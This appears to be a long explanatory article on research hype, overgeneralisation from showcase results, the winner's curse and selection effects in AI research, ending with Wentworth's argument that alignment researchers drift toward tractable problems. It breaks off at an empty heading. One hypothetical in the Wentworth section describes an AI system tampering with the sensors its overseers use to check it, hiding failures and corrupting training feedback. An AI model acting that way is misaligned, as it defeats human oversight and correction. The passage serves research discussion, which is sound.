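# How research hype and overgeneralisation from showcase results arise in AI research

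## Showcase results, and how claims outgrow them

Research hype is wording or expectations that go beyond what the evidence supports. Overgeneralisation is a narrower fault, in which a claim or a reader's belief covers more ground than the evidence does. In artificial intelligence, both often begin with a showcase result, a success that researchers choose to display because it shows a method at its best. Showcase results are legitimate, since a new method has to work somewhere first and an example is the quickest way to explain what it does. They become a problem when people mistake the success for mastery of the whole problem, and then hire, invest, regulate or plan their own research on that assumption.

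Suppose a research group has a method for making language models (programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text) reason better. The group tests it on 20 kinds of task. The model does clearly better on three of them, say arithmetic word problems, timetabling and logic puzzles, and about the same on the other 17. The group writes a paper about the three and ends the abstract with "Our method solves reasoning in language models."

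### Four things that people call hype

The three successes may be real, and the method may reliably help with timetables. The only mistake is then overgeneralisation, the step from "these three tasks" to "reasoning". Rechecking the data won't expose it, because every number in the paper is correct. *ScientistCrew* (2026), which describes a team of AI agents that writes and checks research papers, reports a similar problem. People checked five finished papers by hand, some written by the team and some by a single AI agent, and found that the numbers were almost always right. But one or two sentences in each paper made a claim about a wider class of methods or settings than the study had run, while reading like a fair summary. Once the automatic auditor could link such a sentence to a supported claim, it accepted the wider wording too. Five papers is a very small sample, but it shows how a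 check on facts can miss a claim that is too broad.

Alternatively, the method may help with timetabling only a little, and the paper may report a lucky run. A nine-point gain might then shrink to three when another group repeats the experiment. Showcasing the best results makes it more likely that luck has exaggerated a real effect (statisticians call this the winner's curse).

The result could also be wrong. The logic puzzles and their answers might have been in the model's training data, so that it recalled the solutions instead of working them out, or a bug in the scoring script might have counted blank answers as correct.

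Finally, the group might have written a scrupulous abstract, with "three tasks out of 20" in it, and then called the result stunning and added that it could one day transform medicine. All of that could be true. The philosopher Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, treats hype as an error of communication that can occur even when the underlying science is sound. Her example is a 2016 Washington Post story headed "Stanford researchers 'stunned' by stem cell experiment that helped stroke patient walk". The trial had 18 patients and no comparison group, and its design could test only whether the treatment was safe. The article mentioned the small number and the focus on safety. Intemann allows that one might still call the headline false, since the trial could not show what made the patient walk, but she puts more weight on the article's overall impression, which invited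 lay readers to infer far more than 18 patients could support. She also argues that calling something hype takes a value judgement about what the communication was for and what counts as exaggeration in that setting, so if she is right, nobody can measure hype just by counting excited words.

It helps to distinguish lucky scores, bugs and overgeneralisation because each needs a different check. A second run will expose a lucky score but not an overbroad abstract. Reading the code may reveal a bug. Overgeneralisation can be checked by listing what the group tested and comparing the list with what the abstract covers.

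### Where the scope grows

The scope of a claim is the range of models, tasks and conditions it covers. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) splits a claim into four parts: a hypothesis, a strength, a boundary within which it applies, and a status such as "possible", "supported" or "demonstrated". People can make very different claims from the same hypothesis. If an AI system proposes a mechanism behind a disease, a modest claim is that the mechanism was supported in certain cell lines under certain laboratory conditions. A strong claim is that it is a general principle of the disease, and a wild one is that the system has discovered a clinically validated therapy. In the invented paper, the hypothesis that the method improves reasoning stays the same, while the boundary widens from three tasks to all tasks and the status changes from "worked here" to "solves".

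Such movement can happen when researchers choose a project, when they report it, and when other people read the report.

Selection begins with the choice of project, where it is easiest to overlook. The group picked 20 tasks whose answers a computer can mark. That is sensible, and it gives the group visible progress to report, whether or not that progress bears on the final goal. But even if the method succeeded on all 20 tasks, the group would not know how well it handles reasoning that no computer can mark, such as weighing a legal argument. The available tools similarly limit which cases researchers can study. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced what happens inside one of Anthropic's models and called their cases "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools".

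The report omits the 17 failures and the words "on three tasks". James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this overstatement in *RIGOURATE*. They compare the claims in a paper's abstract and introduction with the evidence in its body, and find that overstated claims are rarely false outright but typically stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. In one part of the literature, *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) found that 41% of the papers it coded made at least one claim more general than the evidence justified. This was more common in papers that discussed "AI" generically or left the system vague. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, blame a habit in machine-learning research of treating a score on a standard test as sufficient support for a claim about benefits to society, which is a quite different kind of claim.

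Readers can then overgeneralise from even a careful report. Someone who reads about success on three tasks may tell a colleague that language models can reason now. Another reader may assume that success on three tasks is a first step towards success on all 20 (the first-step fallacy). Scientists are readers too, and Kou and colleagues argue that they cite the grand claims of earlier papers to gain authority and funding for new ones, whether or not the promised benefits arrived. Kou and colleagues do not measure how often this happens, but later papers can easily repeat a claim without checking the results on the original 20 tasks.

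### Failures travel the same way

A sceptic could overgeneralise from the same experiment too, by showcasing a few of the 17 failures and concluding that language models cannot reason.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes a composite case of how a claim grows. A clinical study tests GPT-4o mini, a small model that was outdated by 2026, in its simplest setup, without step-by-step reasoning, tools or web search. The abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and the claim then reaches doctors and regulators. Each person has behaved reasonably, but the model's name and settings have been lost. Gringras and Salahshoor gathered 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, and estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about AI as a category. They also estimate that the median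 paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time on an index of general capability. That figure relies on guessed test dates. Among the 746 papers that give the date, the gap is about 3.5 points, so its direction is much more certain than its size. They also don't know whether a stronger model would have passed the tests that the weaker ones failed.

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, traced how researchers cited a 2017 experiment in which small automatic additions to a text fooled programs that answer questions about it. The best program in that experiment scored 81 on ordinary questions and 39 on one set of altered ones. By 2019 a newer program scored 89 and 69, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about "current" systems. Bowman also points to tests that people build by keeping only the questions a chosen system gets wrong, which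 is the reverse of showcasing its successes. That system is then certain to score zero, and systems that closely resemble it should do very badly too. People can build such a test against any system that makes mistakes, so the zero doesn't measure the system's ability.

### Some terms for weighing a result

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring, which lets different groups compare their methods. Researchers usually rank methods by average score, which can hide large differences between tasks. If the invented method gains 20 points on each of its three good tasks and nothing on the other 17, its average rises by three points, which may be enough for first place when the top scores are close. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten public benchmarks and found that in more than half of the comparisons between top models, the winner lacked at least one property that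 readers tend to assume: a gain of meaningful size, a gain that is consistent across tasks, or a lead that survives the removal of a dataset.

A baseline is a simpler or older method that researchers compare with a new one. If telling the model to check its work improves results on the three tasks as much as the new method does, the new method has added nothing over that baseline.

The base rate is the share of all comparable attempts that succeed or fail. Here the success rate is 3 out of 20, or 15%, but a reader of the paper sees 3 out of 3. Judging a new idea by a base rate also requires a reference class, the set of past attempts to compare it with, and the choice is seldom obvious. The invented method could be grouped with other reasoning methods or with every idea that once looked good on three tasks, and the two classes could have very different success rates.

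A model can also score well by learning quirks of its training data, so researchers test it on data of a different kind, for example hospital rotas after training on school timetables. A re-test is a new trial of a published method under equal and stated conditions, preferably by people with no stake in the result.

### Mechanistic interpretability in brief

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set a demanding standard for success. Under this standard, researchers should be able to use what they have learned to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

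A neuron, the basic part of a network, combines incoming numbers and passes on one number, its activation. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is French". Researchers can look for this feature by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell French from other text using only the network's activations. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, restricted such probes to very few neurons and found single neurons that were active almost only on French. Switching off one such neuron raised prediction error on French text by 8% in a small model, but by only 0.2% in a much larger one. The "French neuron" was also active on French names in other languages.

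Most neurons, however, respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks overlap features to store more of them than they have neurons. But these mixed responses don't prove superposition. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, two features can be perfectly separate and still lie in directions that don't line up with individual neurons, so that each neuron responds to both.

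A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to find French features whose removal mainly harmed the model's French. But in six layers of one model, the second-ranked French feature was also among the top two for Spanish. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) studied five other languages and added a baseline of random strings of word fragments. Nearly all the features that fired on every sample of a language also fired on these strings, typically leaving fewer than five per language. From the features that remained after this comparison, they built steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour, in this case to make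 it write in a chosen language, including French.

A circuit is a group of connected parts that together carry out part of a neural network's computation. Lindsey and colleagues traced one that completes a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit". Features for "opposite" and "small" did the same job in English and Chinese, while separate features tracked the language, and swapping those changed the language of the answer. When they published the result, they said that their examples were success cases, which they called "existence proofs", and that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they had tried.

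## What selection and chance predict before any study is done

Showcase results can mislead even when nobody cheats or exaggerates. Researchers test many ideas, some useless ones appear to work by chance, and people mostly hear about the successes. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much harm this can do.

Suppose researchers test 200 ideas for improving language models, and 20 of the ideas work. The experiments have a power of 80%, meaning that they detect 80% of the ideas that work, and a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that 5% of the useless ideas look good by chance. On average, 16 of the 20 good ideas and 9 of the 180 useless ones appear to succeed. The researchers publish these 25 successes, of which only 16 (64%) are real.

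### How many successes are real

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave a general formula for this share. Statisticians call the share of ideas that work, before anyone tests them, the prior. Ioannidis uses odds instead, but the formula comes to the same thing:

share of successes that are real = (prior × power) ÷ (prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate)

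In the example this is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%.

Now suppose that each group tries five variants of its idea, with different settings, and reports the best one. If the variants succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one variant of a useless idea passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, which gives 41 false successes. Nearly all of the 20 good ideas succeed too, so about 33% of the successes are real. Ioannidis derives the same result for several teams that test one idea separately, when people notice only the team that succeeded. Real variants usually share code and test questions, so their results are correlated, and the number of false successes would fall between 9 and 41.

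Ioannidis also adds a term for bias, the share of would-be failures that researchers report as successes because of how they designed, analysed or wrote up the study. If that share is 10%, the original 200 ideas yield about 16 true and 26 false successes, even with one variant each. Ioannidis expects more bias where methods are still experimental and researchers report only the "best" results, and he gives artificial intelligence methods as an example. He also expects single findings to be less reliable in fashionable fields, because more teams are trying for the same discovery.

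A real effect may still not carry over to other models or tasks. The share of successes that carry over is the share that are real multiplied by the chance that a real effect carries over. If that chance is one in two, 64% becomes 32%, and 33% becomes about 16%. One in two is only an assumption, and the formula gives no way to find a better number. Anyone who reads "it works on timetables" as "it works on planning" is also assuming some chance of carrying over, usually without stating it.

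### How far one showcase should move a reader

Readers can use the same arithmetic to decide how much a result should change their mind. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, recommends a simpler form based on Bayes' rule, which multiplies the initial odds that the idea works by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more often a working idea produces such a result than a useless one does. For a single unbiased study, it is the power divided by the false-positive rate, here 80 ÷ 5 = 16. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. One success raises them to 16 to 9, which is 64% again.

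When the group reports the best of five variants, a working idea almost always yields a showcase, but a useless one does so 23% of the time, so the ratio between the two rates falls to about 4.4. The table gives the probability that an idea works, given different base rates. The last column is for cases where an independent group has also re-tested the winning variant once and succeeded, with the same 80% power and 5% false-positive rate.

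| Base rate | After one success in a single test | After a success picked from five variants | After that pick and a successful re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 8% | 59% |
| 10% | 64% | 33% | 89% |
| 30% | 87% | 65% | 97% |
| 50% | 94% | 82% | 99% |

A showcase is still evidence, and a reader who ignores it also makes a mistake. With a base rate of 10%, even the best of five variants should more than triple the reader's confidence that the idea works. But the evidence gets weaker with every variant the group tried. With 100 independent variants, a useless idea would almost always produce a showcase too, so the reader's confidence should stay at about 10%. Readers often can't tell how many variants a group tried, since papers don't have to report it.

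The last column shows why a re-test is valuable. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, accept Ioannidis's pessimism about single findings but show that a larger share of findings are true once they have been replicated. The re-test has to be fresh, however, because the selection problem returns if ten groups try to repeat the result and only the one that succeeds publishes.

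### What if the prior is wrong?

These results depend on the assumed prior, and critics have attacked Ioannidis's assumptions from the start. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, a later paper on the model, notes that critics have called them pessimistic. Goodman and Greenland (2007) agree that more claims are false than many people suspect, but they call the proof partly circular because the model limits how much any study can prove. The bias term illustrates this limit. Suppose an experiment found all 20 good ideas and passed none of the 180 useless ones, but 10% bias still turned 18 of those 180 failures into reported successes. Only 53% of the reported successes would be real, and more data could not raise that share. Ioannidis (2007) replied that he had given the formula with and without bias, and that even without bias, the share of true findings is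 probably below half for most research other than large or randomised studies.

Estimates of the share of false findings in medical journals are lower than the title of the 2005 paper suggests. Jager and Leek (2013), in *An estimate of the science-wise false discovery rate*, collected 5,322 p-values from the abstracts of five leading journals. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Significant p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 when there is no effect and cluster near zero when there is one. Jager and Leek used the mixture of these two patterns to estimate that 14% of the reported findings were false.

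Two other statisticians, Benjamini and Hechtlinger, thought 30% or more was more realistic, Science News reported in *To make science better, watch out for statistical flaws*. Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, then used a different method to estimate the largest share of false positives that fits the data. They got 13% for clinical trials, with a range of 8% to 21%. They also found clear signs that selective publication exaggerates effect sizes, so even when a drug works, its published benefit can be too large.

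These results conflict with Ioannidis less than they seem to. He had estimated that about 85% of the findings from good, large randomised trials are true, assuming that half of the treatments tested really work. That leaves 15% false, very close to the later estimates. Drugs that reach a large trial have usually passed earlier tests, so a high prior is reasonable for them. A new trick for training language models may have a much lower prior, or a higher one if it only adjusts something that already works. Jager and Leek's method also assumes that researchers report every p-value below 0.05. They recognised that reporting only the smallest of 20 p-values would break this assumption, and picking a showcase result is closer to that. Their 14% is therefore a poor guide to AI, where estimating the base rate requires counting all the attempts, including unpublished ones.

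### Why the best score is too high

The winner's curse also inflates the scores of methods that do work. Suppose 20 methods each have a true score of 70 on some benchmark. Each test adds random noise with a standard deviation of one point, so about two-thirds of the scores land between 69 and 71. The average score is 70, but the best of the 20 will be about 71.9 on average. If only the winning group publishes, readers see a gain of almost two points over methods that are just as good. If someone repeats the test on the winning method, the expected score is 70.

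The winner's curse grows slowly with the number of methods compared. The best score is on average 0.85 points too high with three methods and about 2.5 points too high with 100. Both figures assume that the random errors in the methods' scores are independent.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the same problem in decision-making. Managers who choose the project with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are right on average, because the top estimate is more likely than the others to be too high. The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart. If one method truly scores 80 and the other 19 score 70, the best method wins because it is better, and its score needs almost no correction. In a later correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that a simulation error had made some of their figures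 for the expected disappointment wrong, but that this relationship still held.

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustment, or "disciplined skepticism". In the simplest case, the reader moves each score towards the average of all the methods. The fraction of the gap that remains is the variance (standard deviation squared) of the true scores divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. For example, let the average be 70 and the standard deviation of the noise be one point. If the true scores also have a standard deviation of one point, half of the gap remains, and a reported 72 becomes 71. If their standard deviation is three points, nine-tenths remains, and 72 becomes 71.8. If all the methods are equally good, nothing remains and the best guess is 70. The reader needs the other methods' scores to make this adjustment, and a showcase omits them.

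Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the winner's curse on 14 public leaderboards for language models. They repeatedly drew random sets of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models on each set, and measured how far the winner's score on that set exceeded its score on the full benchmark. The estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest figure on a benchmark of only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the two leaders in a February 2026 snapshot both scored 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues lowered to 78.3%.

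The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. A typical record was therefore weak evidence that the new leader was better than the old one, though many small steps can still add up to a real gain. More tasks would reduce the inflation, but halving it takes about four times as many.

### Large tests remove luck but not choice

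One objection is that many AI benchmarks are large enough for luck to matter little. If a method gets 70% of independent questions right, its score on 50 questions has random noise of about 6.5 points. The noise falls to one point with about 2,100 questions and to less than half a point with 10,000. If all the methods answer the same questions, they also share much of the remaining luck, since an easy batch raises every score without changing the ranking.

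Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured this on their own software, Orcetra, which automatically chooses and adjusts a machine-learning model for a table of data. In their first comparison with two established tools, Orcetra won on 57.1% of 513 datasets, with each tool given a nominal 60 seconds per dataset. They then found that Orcetra had picked its best model using the test data, which the other tools had used only once, at the end. It had also overrun its time limit, taking a median of 120 seconds per dataset. On the datasets they reran under fair conditions, its share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, roughly what three equally good tools would each win.

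Picking the winner on the test data inflated Orcetra's accuracy by at most 0.27 points. A standard bound that ignores the shared questions is about five times as large. Picking the winner this way explained 4.8 points of the fall in Orcetra's share of wins, and the extra computing time explained most of the rest. The objection is therefore largely right about luck, but the original comparison was still badly wrong, and a larger test set would not have fixed the unequal computing time.

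The same can happen when researchers tune their own method more carefully than the baseline. *Show Your Work (2019)* warned that more intensive tuning alone can produce an improvement, echoing a 2018 call by Sculley and colleagues for more rigour in machine learning. Sculley was more worried by the time of *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), which described the evaluation of generative AI as "at a crisis point". These systems accept almost any input and can produce almost any output, often with no single correct answer, so evaluators have many more choices to make.

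Tuning the instructions given to a language model (the prompt) is a common example. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had automatic tuners write prompts for 11 models, which answered mathematics and law questions. The best prompt's score on the questions used to choose it was, on average, 1 to 3 points above their reference value. Part of that gap isn't luck, because the reference is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, including the weaker ones. For a fairer comparison, they also chose the prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, repeating this with different splits. The average score was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when the same questions were used for both choosing and scoring.

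Selection can distort results more when a system chooses among many versions of itself using few questions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops (2026)* studied loops in which a language model proposes changes and the loop keeps those that score best. The reported gains were larger than the real ones. Checking the gains on a small separate set of questions removed this bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

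Researchers also choose the tasks. Suppose that a new method is no better than the old one on average, but the true difference varies between tasks with a standard deviation of two points. On its best three of 20 tasks, the new method will be ahead by almost three points on average. Larger test sets don't shrink this gain, because it is real on those three tasks, but claiming it for tasks in general would be overgeneralisation. *The Benchmark Lottery (2021)* argues that factors other than a method's quality, such as the choice of benchmark, can decide which method looks best.

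### How careless methods spread without cheating

In these examples researchers' habits stay the same, but success can change them. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated 100 laboratories that never cheat. The laboratories start with the prior of 10%, power of 80% and false-positive rate of 5% used above. Each has a level of effort, and more effort means fewer false positives but slower work. A test of a new idea can be published only if its result is positive. At every step an old laboratory closes, and one with a strong publication record founds a new laboratory that copies its methods with small random changes.

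When Smaldino and McElreath held power constant in their simulation and let effort change, effort fell. At the lowest effort, the false-positive rate is 67%, so 200 ideas produce 16 true and 120 false positives, and only 12% of the positive results are real. But a laboratory that works this way tests ideas faster and gets positive results from more of them, so it publishes almost nine times as many positive results as a careful one. Effort falls because careless laboratories leave more successors, even though nobody in the simulation decides to lower standards.

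Replication slowed the decline in effort but didn't stop it. Effort still fell to its lowest level when half the studies were replications and the original laboratory's penalty for a failed replication was 100 times the reward for a new result. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found a coding error in the original. In the corrected version of one experiment, laboratories turned almost entirely to replication for a while, because even sloppy replications were easy to publish, and then returned to sloppy new work. The main conclusion still held, and Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction.

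The simulation shows that careless methods could spread this way, not that they have. For evidence from real research, Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect small effects was only 24%, with no sign of improvement despite decades of complaints. At that power, the 200 ideas would yield about 5 true and 9 false successes. The persistently low power fits the theory, but researchers may also have kept their studies small because large ones are expensive.

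The outcome also depends on the rule that negative results about new ideas never get published. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens relaxed that rule in a later model, described in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019). They asked how common or prestigious negative results would have to become to slow the decline. Prestige matters because a laboratory gains little from publishing its failures if employers and funders ignore them.

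## Why projects with visible progress attract researchers and money

Careless methods can spread because they lead to faster publication, and similar pressures can affect which problems researchers choose. A researcher with results to show can publish papers and win grants, while one who is stuck on a harder problem may have to give it up. Researchers call this visible progress "traction", whether or not it brings the final goal closer.

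The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks this has distorted his own field, AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) compared most of his colleagues to the drunk man in an old joke, who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there.

### Alice, Bob and their funders

Wentworth imagines two new researchers, each with a few months to try something. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. If she had stayed, she might have burned out, or her funders might have noticed her lack of results and stopped paying her. Bob chooses debate, in which AI systems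 argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. He soon has some small but tangible results, feels that he is making progress, and continues with his funders' support.

Some problems yield results much sooner than others, and researchers tend to stay with the problems that give them results and leave the rest. Funders can't easily measure how much a project improves humanity's chances of survival, so they judge it by its output. If all this is true, people and money will go to the easy problems even when everyone is honest and works hard.

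None of these premises is about how valuable the problems are. Wentworth says so, and accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

### A model with two problems

Suppose that 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one. Each year, 10% of the people on the hard problem and 80% of those on the easy one get results and stay. The rest choose again at random between the two. After one year, 10 people stay on the hard problem and 80 on the easy one. The other 110 split evenly, so the hard problem has 65 people. That number falls to about 49 after two years and settles near 36, because about 33 people a year then fail on each problem and half of each group switch to the other.

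Assuming that people choose topics at random overstates how many move to the hard problem, because people who change topics can see where others are succeeding. The last column of the table instead assumes that they choose topics in proportion to the number of successes on each. If 10 of the year's 90 successes were on the hard problem, one in nine of the people changing topics moves to it.

| Time | People on the hard problem if leavers choose at random | People on the hard problem if leavers follow the results |
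|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| After 1 year | 65 | 22 |
| After 2 years | 49 | 3 |
| After 3 years | 42 | Fewer than 1 |
| Long run | 36 | 0 |

Someone working on the easy problem is eight times as likely to get a result in a given year, regardless of what either problem is worth. If a result on the hard problem is worth 100 times as much as one on the easy problem, the drift toward the easy problem does great harm. If it is worth only twice as much, the drift is an improvement, at least until the easy problem gets so crowded that extra people add little.

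In the model, an observer who only counted the people working on each problem could hardly tell a difficult problem from an impossible one. If nobody could ever make progress on the hard problem, random choice would still leave 33 people on it in the long run, compared with 36 when one in ten succeeds each year.

### Flinching, and theories that suit a laboratory

Wentworth also sees newcomers avoid hard problems before properly trying them, so he doesn't think selection explains everything. His example is Carol, who is also interested in eliciting latent knowledge. She realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would hide failures and spoil the training feedback. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and turns back to something easier. Wentworth calls this a reflexive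 flinch and thinks she finds her reasons afterwards. She may say that the easier version is still useful progress, or that it will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the rest.

This part of the argument is harder to test, because someone who has flinched and someone who has thought carefully about the best place to start may give the same reasons. Wentworth says that people who flinch can always find another rationalisation, so a good answer from Carol wouldn't count against his claim. He admits that he is speculating about what other researchers are thinking, and that they would probably find his account unfair.

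Wentworth also describes how selection can act on theories. In his hypothetical example, the head of an AI company wants to build human-level AI first and needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks that alignment is very difficult and that racing is incompatible with it. With some effort, the company head can read the other adviser's views as allowing a race. The company adopts those views, and its staff end up with a version even more favourable to racing. The company chooses the theory because it suits its plans, whether or not anyone has made progress with it. The story is plausible, but Wentworth gives no evidence of how often companies choose this way.

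### Do scientists avoid risky topics?

Biomedical research provides some evidence on a much larger scale. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, built a network of chemicals from about 6.5 million abstracts, linking two chemicals if they appeared in the same article. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in new articles repeated known ones. Possible new links outnumbered known ones 22 to 1 at the start of that period and 188 to 1 at the end, but the share of new links in articles hardly changed.

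Published articles that took risks got more citations. Those that introduced a new chemical averaged 12.90, those that only linked known chemicals in a new way averaged 11.00, and those that did neither averaged 8.38. But a scientist also has to consider the chance of publishing nothing. For a scientist who cares only about citations, a new link is worth trying only if it is at least 76% as likely to lead to a publication as a safe project (8.38 ÷ 11.00). For a new chemical, the figure is 65%. Foster and colleagues doubted that risky projects succeed that often, and concluded that safe projects are usually the better choice. They suggest that scientists who take the risk anyway may be hoping for exceptional recognition, since winners of major prizes had introduced new chemicals and links more often than their peers.

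The researchers couldn't check the success rates because failed projects don't produce articles. For the same reason, scientists may be bolder than the published record suggests. If new links were half as likely as old ones to reach publication, they would make up about a quarter of what scientists tried, rather than the 14.2% found in published work.

Funders can encourage risky projects by tolerating failure. In 1980, reviewers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, advised Mario Capecchi to drop a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, had strong evidence within four years, and later shared a Nobel Prize. His story is also a showcase result, because we don't hear such stories from scientists whose gambles failed. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) therefore compared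 two groups of scientists in *Incentives and Creativity* rather than relying on a single case.

Azoulay and colleagues compared two groups of scientists. The first was 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder that typically supports people for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first review. The second group had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended on grants from funders such as the NIH, whose typical grant lasted three years, paid for a defined project, and was hard to renew after a failure. The institute's support raised a scientist's output by an estimated 39%, and the number of articles among the most cited 1% by an estimated 96%. The institute's scientists also published 35% more articles that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment.

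The higher numbers of both hits and flops are consistent with scientists taking bigger risks. But the institute also selected outstanding scientists, rather than choosing at random, and gave them generous budgets. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for earlier publications and funding, but other differences between the groups may remain.

In the two-problem model, less frequent reviews slow the drift to the easy problem but don't stop it. If people needed only one result every five years, about 70 would still be on the hard problem after the first five years, compared with 38 under yearly reviews. The hard problem would keep losing people after that, because almost nobody would ever leave the easy one.

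A good tool can also draw researchers toward the questions it makes easiest to study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2024) identified about 311,000 papers that used AI among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. But the AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. On a map that placed similar papers close together, a typical sample of AI papers had a 4.63% smaller spread than a sample of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

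AI use was concentrated on topics with plenty of data and was almost unrelated to how popular or well funded a topic already was. Hao and colleagues describe this as science "under the lamp post". The narrowing is modest, though, and they say they can't fully establish cause and effect. They also left out computer science, so their results are at best an analogy for what happens within AI research.

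### Who works on what in AI safety

Head counts for AI safety are much rougher. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates the full-time staff in many research directions, based on about two hours' work on each. The figure for pragmatic interpretability comes from *Pragmatic interpretability* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025), on the review's website. The same person may work in several of these directions, so the rows shouldn't be added up.

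| Direction | Aim | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Work out the circuits inside a network | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Find features with SAEs and similar tools | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Use simple tools, such as probes, on specific safety problems | 30–60 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | Find what a model knows but doesn't say | 20–40 |
| Lie and deception detectors | Detect when a model is lying | 10–50 |
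| Model diffing | Find what extra training has changed in a model | 10–30 |

By the same review's estimate, more than 500 people work on adjusting the behaviour of current models through training, which most of the large AI companies do. A few dozen still work on Alice's problem, although working on it with today's models, whose answers people can often check, may be easier than what she attempted. Arb Research also warns that the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that people can already write papers about. Its count will therefore miss some of the researchers who have nothing to show yet, who are the people Wentworth is worried about.

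*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) instead counts staff by organisation, and finds about 600 people in technical AI safety and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. Its table lists 122 people at organisations that focus on interpretability, but only eight at active organisations for agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. Another ten had worked on agent foundations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the table lists as having stopped technical research in 2024.

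The comparison is crude because each organisation gets a single label. All 40 people listed at Anthropic count towards interpretability, for example, while Google DeepMind's 30 count as miscellaneous. One reader noted that the estimates for past years keep rising and suggested the current total might be 50–100% too low. Even doubling the figure for agent foundations would leave a very large gap.

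Interpretability's popularity fits Wentworth's argument, but easy results can't be the only reason for it. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked which research direction would reduce existential risk the most, six named mechanistic interpretability, more than chose any other direction, and two spoke against it. Four were excited about testing models from the outside. Some thought interpretability was speculative but could be hugely valuable, and Neel Nanda, who works on it, put it in the "big if true" category. The interviewer looked for a range of opinions, but nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, so the sample probably leaves out some of the people most sympathetic to Wentworth.

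Mechanistic interpretability has an extremely ambitious goal, but researchers can publish a new feature or circuit every few months while working towards it. Agent foundations offers fewer such intermediate results. Researchers may therefore be more likely to stay with a problem if they can show results often, even if the whole problem is just as hard.

### Is it wrong to search under the light?

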